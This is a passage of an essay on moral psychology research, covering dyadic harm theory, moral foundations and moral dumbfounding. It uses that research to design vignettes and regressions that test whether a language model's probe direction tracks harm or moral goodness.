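These results count against a theory in which harm alone determines wrongness, but the dyadic theory also includes norms and feelings. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* later extended the dyadic theory by giving feelings a more explicit role, and disgust might remain even when an impure act is accidental. Sweetman and McManus say that their results fit either several separate moral systems or a single system that weighs intent differently for different kinds of act.

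### Is the dyadic theory circular?

The dyadic theory may be impossible to refute if its defenders can always find another victim. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, respond to this worry by distinguishing a definition from an empirical claim. If "immoral" simply means "perceived as harmful", no evidence could show that an immoral act was harmless. But they read the theory as predicting that anyone who judges an act immoral will also perceive harm in it. Researchers can test this by asking people whether an act is immoral and whether it is harmful, without deciding either question themselves.

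The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia seemed to provide counterexamples, since some people said an act hurt nobody but was still wrong everywhere. *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) objects that the researchers never established what the participants counted as harm. Asking whether anyone was "hurt" may have made people think of physical injury. The researchers also assumed that offence isn't a harm, although most participants said the disgusting acts would bother them. Nor did the researchers test whether people thought God or the community had suffered. The objection weakens the counterexamples, but it doesn't show that the participants perceived harm.

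Asking about harm more broadly creates a different problem. If offence, pollution and disrespect all count as harm, "How harmful was it?" means almost the same as "How wrong was it?", and the answers will agree whatever caused the judgement. Suppose people judge acts by disgust alone, then guess how harmful each act must be from how wrong it seems. If the random error in their guesses has half the standard deviation of the wrongness ratings, harm and wrongness will correlate at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. This would look like strong support for the dyadic theory, even though harm did not influence anyone's judgement.

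Both sides accept that judging an act wrong can make people see harm in it, so a correlation between perceived harm and judged wrongness can't decide between them. Changing people's beliefs about harm would be more informative. Suppose a priest convinces the Brahmins that eating chicken can't affect a dead father's soul. If that harm was their reason for condemning the son, they should now condemn him much less. If they also care about defilement for its own sake, much of their disapproval should remain. A dyadic theorist who then proposed another victim would need independent evidence that the Brahmins had that victim in mind.

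The dyadic theory isn't circular as long as researchers measure harm independently of wrongness. When Piazza and colleagues did so with plain questions about pain and well-being, harm explained only part of what people condemn. A broader definition of harm makes it easier to defend the claim that every wrong is a perceived harm, but the claim then rules out less.

### What each side implies for a probe

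The two theories make different predictions about how well a harm direction could match people's judgements of wrongness.

| What the direction tracks | If the dyadic theory is right | If the pluralists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Words for violence and injury | It misses harm in mild wording and harm to abstract victims | It misses these harms and wrongs that don't depend on harm |
| Pain and reduced well-being | It misses perceived damage to things like souls or nations | It also misses unfairness, disloyalty and impurity that cause no pain |
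| Perceived harm of every kind | It could match human judgements closely | It matches where harm and wrongness coincide, and fails elsewhere |

Even if the dyadic theory is right, the match in the last row isn't guaranteed. Every wrong could be a perceived harm while some perceived harms aren't wrong, such as a prison sentence that people think is deserved. The theory handles such cases partly through norms, so a direction that tracked perceived harm but not broken norms could still score a just punishment as bad.

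The match would also depend on whose perceptions the direction reflected. If liberals and conservatives see different victims, a direction based on one camp's assumptions about vulnerability would not match the other camp's judgments of many acts, even if it perfectly tracked the harm that the first camp perceives.

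## Building cases in which harm and wrongness come apart

A dissociating case is one that a harm detector and a goodness detector should score differently. Some are harmful acts that most people consider permissible, such as necessary surgery. Others are wrongs that hurt nobody, such as secretly breaking a promise to a friend who has died. A test needs both kinds, because a direction could score the surgery cases correctly and still fail to score broken promises as wrong.

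### The four cells

An act can be harmful or harmless and wrong or permissible, which gives four kinds of case. Assault is harmful and wrong, while self-defence and beating a rival fairly are harmful but permissible. Rigging a draw between two equally good prizes is harmless but wrong, and most of daily life is harmless and permissible. Sets of four cases that share a setting, one of each kind, are easier to compare than unrelated examples.

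| Setting | Harmful and wrong | Harmful but permissible | Harmless but wrong | Harmless and permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Dan takes a shortcut and beats Raj to the prize | Dan stays on the route and beats Raj to the prize | Dan takes a shortcut and still comes last | Dan stays on the route and comes last |
| Draw | Eve rigs a draw for a holiday and a pen, and Tom gets the pen | Eve holds a fair draw for a holiday and a pen, and Tom gets the pen | Eve rigs a draw for two equally good holidays | Eve holds a fair draw for two equally good holidays |
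| Promise | Mia sells a dead friend's guitar, which she promised to keep, and his daughter is heartbroken | Mia sells a dead friend's guitar, as he said she could, and his daughter is heartbroken | Mia sells a dead friend's guitar, which she promised to keep, and nobody ever knows | Mia sells a dead friend's guitar, as he said she could, and nobody ever knows |

Each row varies two facts independently, such as whether Dan cheats and whether Raj loses a prize in the race. Two texts that differ in only one of these facts are a minimal pair, and if a direction scores them differently, the changed fact is the most likely reason. In both of the first two race texts, Dan gains the prize and Raj loses it, so a direction that tracked total welfare would score them about the same, while a goodness direction would score the one where Dan cheats lower.

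Surgery is less useful as a case for separating harm from wrongness because it leaves the patient better off. It would score as good even on a direction that represented only benefit minus harm.

Violent acts work well only for the two harmful cells, as in "Leo punches a man who is attacking him" and "Leo punches a man who is walking past him." The harmless version of an assault is a punch that misses, and a harm detector could still respond to the danger.

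### Telling the detectors apart

A probe's zero is just the line between its two training piles, so the researcher subtracts the average score of the harmless and permissible texts from every other score. If assault then averages −2, the possible directions should give these averages:

| What the direction tracks | Harmful and wrong | Harmful but permissible | Harmless but wrong | Harmless and permissible |
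|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goodness | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| An even mixture | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unjustified harm | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real averages will fall between these patterns, so the researcher fits a regression:

score = a + b_W·W + b_H·H

W is 1 for wrong acts and 0 for permissible ones, and H is 1 for harmful acts and 0 for harmless ones. If m₁ to m₄ are the four averages in the table's order and every cell has the same number of texts, then

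b_W = ½[(m₁ − m₂) + (m₃ − m₄)]

b_H = ½[(m₁ − m₃) + (m₂ − m₄)]

The wrongness coefficient b_W is the average effect of making an act wrong while harm stays the same, and the harm coefficient b_H is the average effect of making it harmful while wrongness stays the same. The harm detector has b_W = 0 and b_H = −2, the goodness detector has b_W = −2 and b_H = 0, and the even mixture has −1 for both.

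A direction that tracks only unjustified harm also gets −1 for both, although it does not respond to harmless wrongs. To distinguish this direction from the mixture, the researcher adds a term for the product W·H, whose coefficient is m₁ − m₂ − m₃ + m₄. The coefficient is 0 for the mixture and −2 for the unjustified-harm direction.

With 20 texts per cell and a standard deviation of 1 within each cell, the standard errors are about 0.22 for b_W and b_H in the simpler regression and about 0.45 for the product term. These are small enough to separate the four patterns, provided the 20 texts come from different settings, because 20 rewordings of the same race would give little more information than one text.

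### Changing one fact at a time

Minimal pairs are harder to write than they look. In the second study of *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, Kürthy and Sousa rewrote four stories about harms that most people accept, so that the harm was just in one version and unjust in the other. Each of 888 Americans read one version and said whether the act was morally wrong.

In the boxing story, the unjust version added an illegal punch. The association between the version people read and their verdict was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match. It was only 0.29 for a story about a boss who doesn't renew two employees' contracts. The two versions of that story differed in how hard the employees had worked, how successful the company already was and how much the boss stood to gain, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these facts.

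The amount of harm may have changed as well. An illegal punch could hurt more than a legal one, and a partner who leaves without explanation could cause more distress than one who explains. Kürthy and Sousa asked readers whether the person could foresee the harm (97% said yes), but not how much harm there was.

Other differences can also give a probe an easy clue:

- **Length.** A permissible harm usually needs a justification, which makes the text longer. In the pair about Leo, "who is walking past him" takes up roughly the same space as "who is attacking him".
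- **Severity.** Harmless wrongs are usually minor, so petty theft is a better match for them than murder.
- **Wording.** If "rigs" and "shortcut" appear only in wrong acts, a probe can learn the words. Some permissible texts should use them too, such as one about a magician who rigs a draw as part of a trick, or a runner who takes a shortcut that the organisers have opened to everyone.

The purity violations in earlier research were often stranger than the harms, so comparisons between them need to control for weirdness. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project, did this by including weird harms. In the study, 314 people judged ordinary harms, weird harms and purity violations, each in a small or a large amount. Larger amounts made both kinds of harm seem worse, but not the purity violations. Weirdness therefore doesn't seem to explain why *Dosage Distinguishes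 Impurity From Harm* (Rottman and Young, 2019) found that amounts matter less for impure acts.

A researcher can use strange acts in the same way to test a direction. A man who eats breakfast in the bath in a wedding dress does nothing wrong, so if he scores much lower than a man who eats at the table, the direction is responding to strangeness.

Emotional tone can cause the same problem. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, measured people's reactions to six stories about incest, cannibalism and sex with a dead animal. In five of the six, disgust correlated more strongly with judged wrongness than perceived risk of harm did. A harmless wrong could therefore get a low score just because it is disgusting. The draw and the race avoid this problem. A gory description of a successful operation would show whether disgust lowers the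 score of a permissible act.

### Using ratings instead of labels

The 0/1 harm codes in the regression are accurate only if the author has judged the harm in each text correctly. Suppose raters see half as much harm in the "harmless" wrongs as in the harmful acts. A pure harm detector would then average −2 on both groups of harmful acts, −1 on the "harmless" wrongs and 0 on the remaining texts. With the 0/1 codes, the regression would give a wrongness coefficient of −0.5 and a harm coefficient of −1.5, so the detector would seem to respond partly to goodness. If the researcher replaces the harm codes with the raters' averages (1, 1, 0.5 and 0), the regression gives the correct coefficients of 0 for wrongness and −2 for harm.

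Wrongness should also be rated rather than coded 0 or 1, because harm makes many wrongs worse. Cheating Raj out of a prize might rate 2.5 for wrongness, and cheating to no effect 1.5. A perfect goodness detector would then average −2.5 on harmful wrongs, −1.5 on harmless wrongs, and 0 on acts that aren't wrong, whether or not they cause harm. With 0/1 codes, its harm coefficient would be −0.5, which looks like a bias towards harm. With rated wrongness, the harm coefficient would be 0.

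The question about harm should be narrow, because answers to a broad one such as "How harmful was this?" partly reflect how wrong the rater thinks the act was. For example, harm ratings might average 1 for acts that are harmful and wrong, 0.3 for acts that are only harmful, 0.7 for acts that are only wrong, and 0 for acts that are neither. Harm and wrongness would then correlate at 0.92, even though the texts were designed to make them independent. The researcher would need about six times as many texts to estimate the wrongness coefficient as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. Asking whether anyone felt pain or ended up worse off, as Piazza and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the harm ratings will reflect wrongness.

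Researchers also need to check that people think the harmless wrongs are wrong. *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* (Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies, with between 80 and 1,312 participants each, in which American internet users judged purity violations based on those in earlier studies. Participants typically rated these acts as only slightly immoral, if immoral at all.

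Earlier studies could miss this because many used scales that ran only from "not immoral" to "very immoral". If everyone considers an act neutral but 10% carelessly tick 4 on a 1-to-7 scale, the average is 1.3, which looks like mild disapproval. Kollareth and colleagues instead used a scale from immoral to moral and marked the neutral point, so careless answers can fall on either side of it.

### Good acts that help nobody in particular

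A two-sided scale can also include acts that are better than neutral, which the four cells leave out. Kind acts are the obvious ones to add, but they usually benefit someone, so a direction that tracked benefit would also score them highly.

Cases in which someone deals fairly but benefits nobody in particular can separate goodness from benefit. Suppose Eve wants to holiday in Rome, and Tom would be equally happy with Rome or Lisbon. Eve could choose Rome without anybody noticing, but she holds a fair draw. Or suppose Mia keeps her dead friend's guitar in a small flat for thirty years because she promised to, though nobody else knows about the promise.

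A detector of harm alone would score these acts the same as waiting for a bus. A detector of benefit would raise the score only for acts such as curing someone's pain, and might lower it for Mia because the guitar takes up space. A goodness detector should score both the cure and the kept promise above waiting for a bus. Pure welfarists may not accept the promise as an anchor, so the researcher should report acts like it separately from acts that help someone.

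### When readers don't believe the story

Cases that are harmless but wrong are the hardest to write, because readers may see a victim where the author described none. Gray, Schein and Ward argued in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that people do this automatically. Their examples included sexually defiling a corpse and watching animals have sex to become aroused. In one experiment, they briefly showed people supposedly harmless wrongs, such as masturbation, and then children's faces. Schein, Ritter and Gray write in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* that people saw suffering in the faces within milliseconds, too quickly for deliberate reasoning. But someone can see suffering in a child's face without believing that masturbation caused it.

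Schein and colleagues then ran three studies on gay marriage, sacrilege and various sex acts. Perceived harm statistically accounted for much, and often all, of the link between disgust and moral condemnation. However, the gay marriage study measured perceived harm by asking how dangerous people thought the world was, not whether they thought gay marriage hurt anyone. Schein and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove what causes what.

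Readers may also reject an explicit statement that nobody suffered. The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about such stories in 2000. At first, 80% said that what Julie and Mark did wasn't OK, and 68% still said so after the interviewer argued that it harmed nobody. Many couldn't explain their judgment, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

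In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) checked whether students believed the story. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable four of its claims were, from 0 (not at all) to 100.

| Claim | Average believability |
|---|---|
| Julie and Mark will keep the secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It won't damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

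In a second study, they interviewed 28 other students, and 21 condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would follow.

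In the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to object. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had said the act wasn't OK. After interviews, only one still condemned it without resolving the contradiction, so the researchers put the rate of true dumbfounding at about 2%.

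The groups of students were small. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. In the interviews, five of the seven students who approved of the act also refused to believe it would have no bad consequences, so expecting harm didn't always lead to condemnation. In the third study, 42% of the students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody, but most of them justified this by appealing to bad consequences in general.

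Whether readers perceive the harm first or condemn the act first matters little for a test of directions. If most readers expect Julie and Mark to suffer, their story doesn't belong among the harmless cases. The model may make the same inference, since it was trained on text by people who think this way. Researchers can ask it the raters' questions about each story, though its answers may not reflect everything in its activations.

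Some readers accept that nobody suffered but condemn the risk. Most people, for example, condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home without hurting anyone. Stanley and colleagues gave 200 people four stories, each ending with a statement that nobody suffered any harm or ill effects. Readers nevertheless rated the likelihood of harmful consequences between 4.1 and 4.9 on average on a seven-point scale, and these ratings correlated with wrongness at 0.54 to 0.63.

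In another experiment, with 636 people, Stanley and colleagues listed either three ways an act could have caused harm or three irrelevant ways events could have gone differently. Listing possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for sex between cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for eating flesh from a donated corpse. The effects are small, but they show that thinking about risk can change a moral judgment. Raters should therefore judge how likely harm was as well as how much occurred, and the regression should include both ratings.

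In the believability ratings, students readily accepted that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, but not that their relationship would be unaffected. This suggests that a case of harmless wrongdoing should rely on plain facts, such as two prizes of equal value, rather than assurances about people's feelings. Leaving out bystanders also helps. In their first study, Kollareth and colleagues described the characters as living alone so that readers would be less likely to imagine someone else getting hurt.

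### Starting with permissible harms

Harmful but permissible acts are an easier first test because nobody has to believe that harm is absent, and they tend to cause less disagreement. In the first study of *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, 301 Americans each read two of six stories, which included a boxing match, a chess game and a break-up. Most saw no injustice in any of the stories, and those who saw none usually saw no moral wrong either. People often disagree about harmless acts that offend them. When Royzman and colleagues gave the story about the flag and the bathroom to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 27% called the act morally wrong and 4% wanted to punish it.

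But familiar examples may be too easy. Royzman and Borislow use a "Database of Exemplars" to explain why people don't condemn some harms, and they doubt that a single condition, such as injustice, separates those harms from wrongs. A model could likewise have learned that boxing and surgery are acceptable without learning why. The test should therefore include unfamiliar cases, such as an invented sport in which adults agree to pinch each other's ears until one gives up.

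If a direction scores boxers, surgeons and people defending themselves as low as attackers who do similar damage, it is tracking harm rather than goodness, and the researcher can show this without disputed cases. A direction that scores them correctly could still be tracking only unjustified harm. A goodness detector and an unjustified-harm detector both give −2 to assault and 0 to self-defence, so adding more permissible harms can't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires wrongs that hurt nobody, and political opponents may not agree on which acts those are.

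## Adding fairness, loyalty and purity cases without taking sides

Political opponents weigh the moral foundations differently, according to *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. If they disagreed as much about particular acts, one camp would judge a case of harmless disloyalty wrong and the other would judge it acceptable, so a researcher couldn't add it to a test without taking a side.

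In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) suggested, as a first approximation, that fairness and related virtues make up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth of it for conservatives. They also wrote that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals don't recognise as moral. A later review, *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, takes their theory to imply that liberals will accuse conservatives of lacking compassion, while conservatives will accuse liberals of lacking love and respect for the nation.

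People also exaggerate these differences. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) surveyed 2,212 Americans about their own moral concerns and those of typical liberals and conservatives. The two sides differed in the expected directions, but each underestimated how much the other shared its values. People also overestimated how strongly typical members of their own side held that side's values. A liberal researcher therefore can't guess which cases conservatives accept, or rely on one conservative colleague to speak for the rest.

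### Comparing acts two at a time

Most items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are about general principles, so two people who disagree about respect for authority may be picturing different acts, such as a child being rude to a parent and a soldier refusing an order.

In a survey experiment in February 2022, the polling company YouGov asked people about particular acts instead. It showed 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US six pairs of one-sentence descriptions each, and they said which act in each pair was more wrong, or that the two were about the same. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each of the 74 descriptions described a violation of one of the five standard foundations, and people made 23,535 comparisons.

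The researchers analysed the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which works out how severe each act is from how often people call it the worse of two. For acts j and j′, the model is

log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k + α_j − α_j′

Y is 1 if the person says act j is worse, 2 if they say the acts are about the same, and 3 if they say act j′ is worse. The acts' severities are α_j and α_j′. The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set how often people answer "about the same".

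Suppose leaving the dog in the rain has severity 1.0 and lying about days off has severity −0.5, with θ₁ = −0.4 and θ₂ = 0.4. The difference in severity is 1.5. The chance that someone calls leaving the dog in the rain worse is σ(−0.4 + 1.5), or 75%, where σ is the logistic function. The chance that they choose that answer or "about the same" is σ(0.4 + 1.5), or 87%. So 12% should say "about the same" and 13% should say the lie is worse.

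The model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates severity at two levels:

α_j = μ_f + ν_j

μ_f is the average severity for the foundation that the act violates, and ν_j is how far the act differs from that average. In the example, care violations might average 0.6, with the dog case 0.4 above that. This structure makes the estimates more stable, which helps because the average vignette appeared in only 256 British and 380 American comparisons.

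The researchers then estimated the severity of every act separately for each political group and how closely the groups' severities correlated. In April 2023, YouGov also asked 2,321 Americans to compare items from the questionnaire in the same way. The table shows the correlations, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Groups | Acts, UK | Acts, US | Questionnaire items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.68) |
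| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 (0.26 to 0.89) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.43 to 0.54) |

People ranked acts in much the same order even when they ranked principles very differently. The correlation for acts was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters, and 0.98 between people who had voted to leave the European Union and those who had voted to remain.

All political groups judged care, fairness and purity violations to be worse, on average, than loyalty and authority violations. Conservatives gave loyalty and authority somewhat more weight than liberals did, but still ranked them below the other three. Ideology made no difference to how severely people judged purity or fairness violations, except that the strongest American liberals may have judged fairness violations more severely.

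The foundation an act violated explained only 38% of the variation in severity in the UK and 31% in the US. Researchers should therefore choose individual cases rather than accept or reject a whole foundation.

### What the correlations leave open

Part of the contrast between acts and principles may come from the range of the items. The vignettes differed far more in severity than the questionnaire items differed in importance, and a wider range raises a correlation even when the amount of disagreement stays the same. Suppose left and right share a common set of ratings, and each side departs from it by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two sides will correlate at 0.91 if the shared ratings have a standard deviation of 0.95, but at only 0.37 if that standard deviation is 0.23. The example reproduces the two American figures with the same amount of disagreement about each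 item.

Range can't explain everything, because the questionnaire items also showed much larger differences between liberals and conservatives in the average weight they gave each foundation. But 0.91 doesn't mean that the two sides agree about 91% of cases, or about any particular case.

The comparisons also have no zero point. The formula uses only the difference between two severities, so adding 2 to every severity would leave the predictions unchanged. A conservative who thinks all 74 acts are wrong could therefore give the same answers as a liberal who thinks the mildest 20 are fine. The results support an anchor pair in which one wrong is worse than the other, but they can't establish that both camps regard a mild betrayal as wrong at all. Adding some plainly innocent acts to the comparisons would help mark the level at which wrongness begins.

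The researchers also kept politics out of the vignettes, partly because responses to a vignette about abortion, for instance, would reflect party allegiance as much as moral intuition. This limits what the experiment can show about political conflict, but it makes the vignettes more suitable as anchors, which should also avoid political disputes.

### Wrongs that both parties condemn

In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked 641 Democrats and Republicans whether six acts were acceptable: wrongful imprisonment, tax fraud, embezzlement, animal abuse, watching child pornography and cheating on a spouse. The sample was representative of the US in age, gender and ethnicity. Fewer than 5% of liberals and fewer than 5% of conservatives accepted any of the acts.

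People in other samples agreed less. In an online study of 346 people, 8.75% of Democrats and 11.32% of Republicans said cheating on a spouse was acceptable. In another study, conducted around a university in the southeastern US, people who were shown a political opponent's verdicts on the six acts called the acts immoral 88% of the time. Adultery would pass a 95% threshold in the representative sample but fail it in the online one, so one survey isn't enough to settle a borderline case.

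Puryear and colleagues also found that people underestimate this agreement. In one study, 700 participants guessed that about 23% of their opponents and 13% of their own side would accept such acts. Offering half of them a bonus for accurate guesses made no significant difference.

Each of the six acts has victims, including those that also seem to fall under other foundations, such as tax fraud, which is unfair, and adultery, which is disloyal. The description of one experiment calls the acts "unambiguously harmful". In Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, three of the researchers attribute the shared moral sense to a concern with protecting vulnerable people from harm. The study shows that opponents can agree almost unanimously about particular acts, but these six can't test the harm-only hypothesis.

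### A selection rule and its cost

A case can join a test of the harm-only hypothesis without taking a political side if it meets four conditions:

1. It describes a concrete act, not a principle or a kind of person.
2. At least 95% of people in each political camp say that the act is wrong. An average over both camps isn't enough.
3. Raters who answer a narrow question about pain and loss see little or no harm in it.
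4. Politicians and campaigners aren't currently fighting over acts of that kind.

The largest ready source of cases is the set of 132 vignettes in *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015), from which the YouGov experiment took its 74. Each vignette has 14 to 17 words and begins "You see", so a probe can't use length to tell them apart. About 30 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated each one for wrongness, then chose the main reason the act was wrong or said it wasn't wrong. Clifford and colleagues kept a vignette only if at least 60% of raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. The set includes 16 odd but innocent acts, such as eating cereal with water instead of milk, which could mark the missing zero point.

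The published ratings allow a rough test of the rule. The table shows how many vignettes at most 5% of raters called "not wrong", and how many of those remain after also requiring that at most 5% of raters gave harm or lack of care as the main reason.

| Foundation | Vignettes | Almost nobody says "not wrong" | And almost nobody gives harm as the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32 | 20 | 0 |
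| Fairness | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| Liberty | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| Authority | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Purity | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Loyalty | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter, for agreement, keeps 71% of fairness vignettes and 63% of care vignettes. This is good evidence that requiring near-unanimity does not leave only cases of harm. The other foundations lose most or all of their cases.

The harm filter is lenient because a rater who gives unfairness as the main reason may also see plenty of harm. Only 3% of raters gave harm as their main reason for condemning a professor who marks a student down out of dislike, but the student is clearly worse off. Most of the 11 fairness cases also leave someone worse off, including one in which a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. Researchers can often fix this by changing the outcome, for example by having the runner still come last, but they would then need new ratings.

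The three remaining authority cases are graffiti on a courthouse, a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, and women talking loudly during a sermon. Somebody has to clean off the graffiti, and the other two disturb an audience. The mayor case also comes close to a dispute about protest and free speech.

The two purity cases are a very drunk woman kissing several strangers on a bus and a family eating their pet dog after a car has killed it. Readers may think the woman is too drunk to consent, which would make her a victim. No rater said that eating the dog wasn't wrong, but a similar story was among the most polarizing in Over and Greenberg's study. People's ratings of the dog story partly followed their ratings of physical harm, and their ratings of the bus story partly followed their ratings of disobedience. Clifford and colleagues leave both cases out of their recommended set of 90,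 so on a strict reading no usable purity case remains.

Loyalty cases fail for a different reason, which is that a betrayal without harm seems to lose much of the agreement that it is wrong. Clifford and colleagues avoided serious betrayals to keep harm out, and wrote about people who embarrass their group in public, such as a mayor who says that the neighbouring town is better. Raters found these the mildest violations of all, at 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The two that came closest to passing, with 6% of raters calling them "not wrong", were an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year and an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

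These counts are sensitive to small changes because each vignette had only about 30 raters, so one person is 3% and two are 6%. Allowing 10% of raters to disagree would raise the number of vignettes that pass the first filter from 0 to 3 for loyalty, from 4 to 9 for authority and from 5 to 10 for purity. The samples had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, so each vignette had about ten raters from each group. One conservative who disagreed would be 3% of the whole sample but 10% of the conservatives. The published ratings are therefore not enough to determine whether any vignette meets the second condition.

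In a second study, Clifford and colleagues correlated conservatism with how severely 416 people judged each kind of violation. The correlation was −0.01 for fairness, 0.11 for authority, 0.12 for loyalty and 0.23 for purity. For physical harm, which included many cases of cruelty to animals, it was −0.20. So the harm cases tilted left about as much as the purity cases tilted right, and a set of anchors that contains only harm isn't politically neutral either. The size of the purity tilt is uncertain, because there was no such tilt in the larger and more representative YouGov experiment.

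### Writing new cases, foundation by foundation

So few existing cases pass the rule that researchers will have to write most of their own. The table gives one candidate for each foundation. Nobody has rated these candidates, and each would have to pass the rule before anyone used it.

| Foundation | Candidate case | Where agreement is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A runner takes a shortcut and still comes last | Taxes, quotas and who deserves what |
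| Loyalty | A man promises to back his friend for club captain, then secretly votes against him. The friend wins anyway and never finds out | Whistleblowers and critics of their own country |
| Authority | A juror secretly listens to music while the judge explains a rule that she already knows | Protest, unjust orders and strict parents |
| Purity | A man urinates on a stranger's grave at night, and rain washes it clean before anyone visits | Sex, food and religious rules |

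Fairness is the easiest foundation to add if the cases are about cheating. Clifford and colleagues wrote about cheating and free riding, and left out unfairness involving race, gender or structural inequality because reactions to it might reflect political attitudes. Their vignettes therefore barely cover equal shares. People who agree that a runner shouldn't take a shortcut can still disagree about whether a fast worker should earn more than a slow one.

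Loyalty cases are safest when they involve small groups with no political associations. According to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group*, how ideology affects the values people endorse depends on whom those values concern. A case about betraying a union or an army may measure what people think of unions or armies. In one existing vignette, a Hollywood star agrees with a foreign dictator's attack on the United States, and 27% of raters saw nothing wrong with it.

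The club vote avoids this, but it adds a promise, which may be what makes the betrayal seem wrong. A researcher can check by writing a second version in which the man breaks the same promise to someone he barely knows. If both versions get the same score, the direction may be responding to broken promises rather than disloyalty.

Authority cases need an authority that both camps consider legitimate and an instruction with an obvious purpose. Courts meet these requirements better than bosses or parents do. Among raters, 19% saw nothing wrong when an intern disobeyed an order to dress professionally and comb his hair, and 13% saw nothing wrong when a teenager ignored a strict curfew. But some readers will think the juror in the candidate case might miss something that matters to the defendant, so raters should also judge the risk of harm.

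Purity remains the hardest of the three to add. The grave case was chosen because people of many political and religious views want others to respect the dead, but raters may see the dead person or the family as a victim. Clifford and colleagues used physical disgust instead of sacred objects, because people can hold a symbol sacred for reasons that belong to another foundation. That choice leaves it unclear whether a low score reflects disgust or wrongness. Some of their purity cases also touch on current disputes. One describes a gay man in a gay bar who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. A low rating for it could reflect hostility to gay people, so the fourth condition would exclude it.

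Purity is also a mixture of several concerns, so a few cases about graves couldn't represent all of it. It might be more accurate to test only respect for the dead and call it that, rather than purity.

### Three separate commitments

Accepting the club vote as an anchor only requires agreeing that a particular act is wrong. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether loyalty matters in itself, or how much it matters compared with harm.

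One person may condemn the man's vote because friends owe each other loyalty. Another may think loyalty has no value of its own, but that secretly breaking promises usually hurts somebody. A third may object only to the deceit. All three would give the case the same label, so 98% agreement in a survey wouldn't show which of these reasons people had.

The weight of loyalty is a further question. Suppose an act's badness is

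badness = harm + λ × disloyalty

where λ is the weight of disloyalty relative to harm. If two acts are equally harmful and one is more disloyal, that act is worse whenever λ is above zero. The answer is the same for a λ of 0.01 and a λ of 100. Pairs that hold harm constant therefore require agreement about the sign of λ at most, and political opponents can accept them while disagreeing greatly about its size.

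The size of λ matters when loyalty and harm conflict. Suppose a nurse discovers that a close friend on the ward has been careless with patients' records. Staying silent would cause patients 1 unit of harm, while reporting her friend would involve 3 units of disloyalty. Reporting is better if λ is below ⅓ and worse if it is above. Agreement about the club vote doesn't settle this, so the nurse's case shouldn't be an anchor.

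If a direction gives the secret vote a lower score than an honest one, it responds to something other than the harm in the story, which counts against the harm-only hypothesis. But this result doesn't show that loyalty raises the score, or that it does so by the right amount.

### Whether loyalty and purity belong in goodness

Some people would reject even the first commitment when it is applied to harmless betrayals and desecrations. They can point out that people have used loyalty, obedience and purity to justify a great deal of cruelty. Large majorities of white Americans once condemned marriage between Black and white people, often in the language of purity, and their agreement didn't make such marriages wrong. On this view, a direction that didn't reflect purity judgments would be better than one that reflected those found in human writing.

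Critics, including the psychologist John Jost in 2012, have also objected that moral foundations theory blurs the difference between describing what people moralise and prescribing what is moral. For example, Haidt and Graham's wording that liberals don't "recognize" certain concerns as moral suggests that these concerns really are moral and that liberals fail to notice. A neutral description would say that conservatives treat these concerns as moral and liberals don't.

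The theory's founders have denied that using more foundations makes anybody more moral. PsyPost's (2010) summary of the 2009 research reports their view that the foundations can have good or bad results, and that respect for authority can lead to prudent discipline or to blind obedience. If a concern can lead to either, the fact that people have it doesn't show that acting on it is good.

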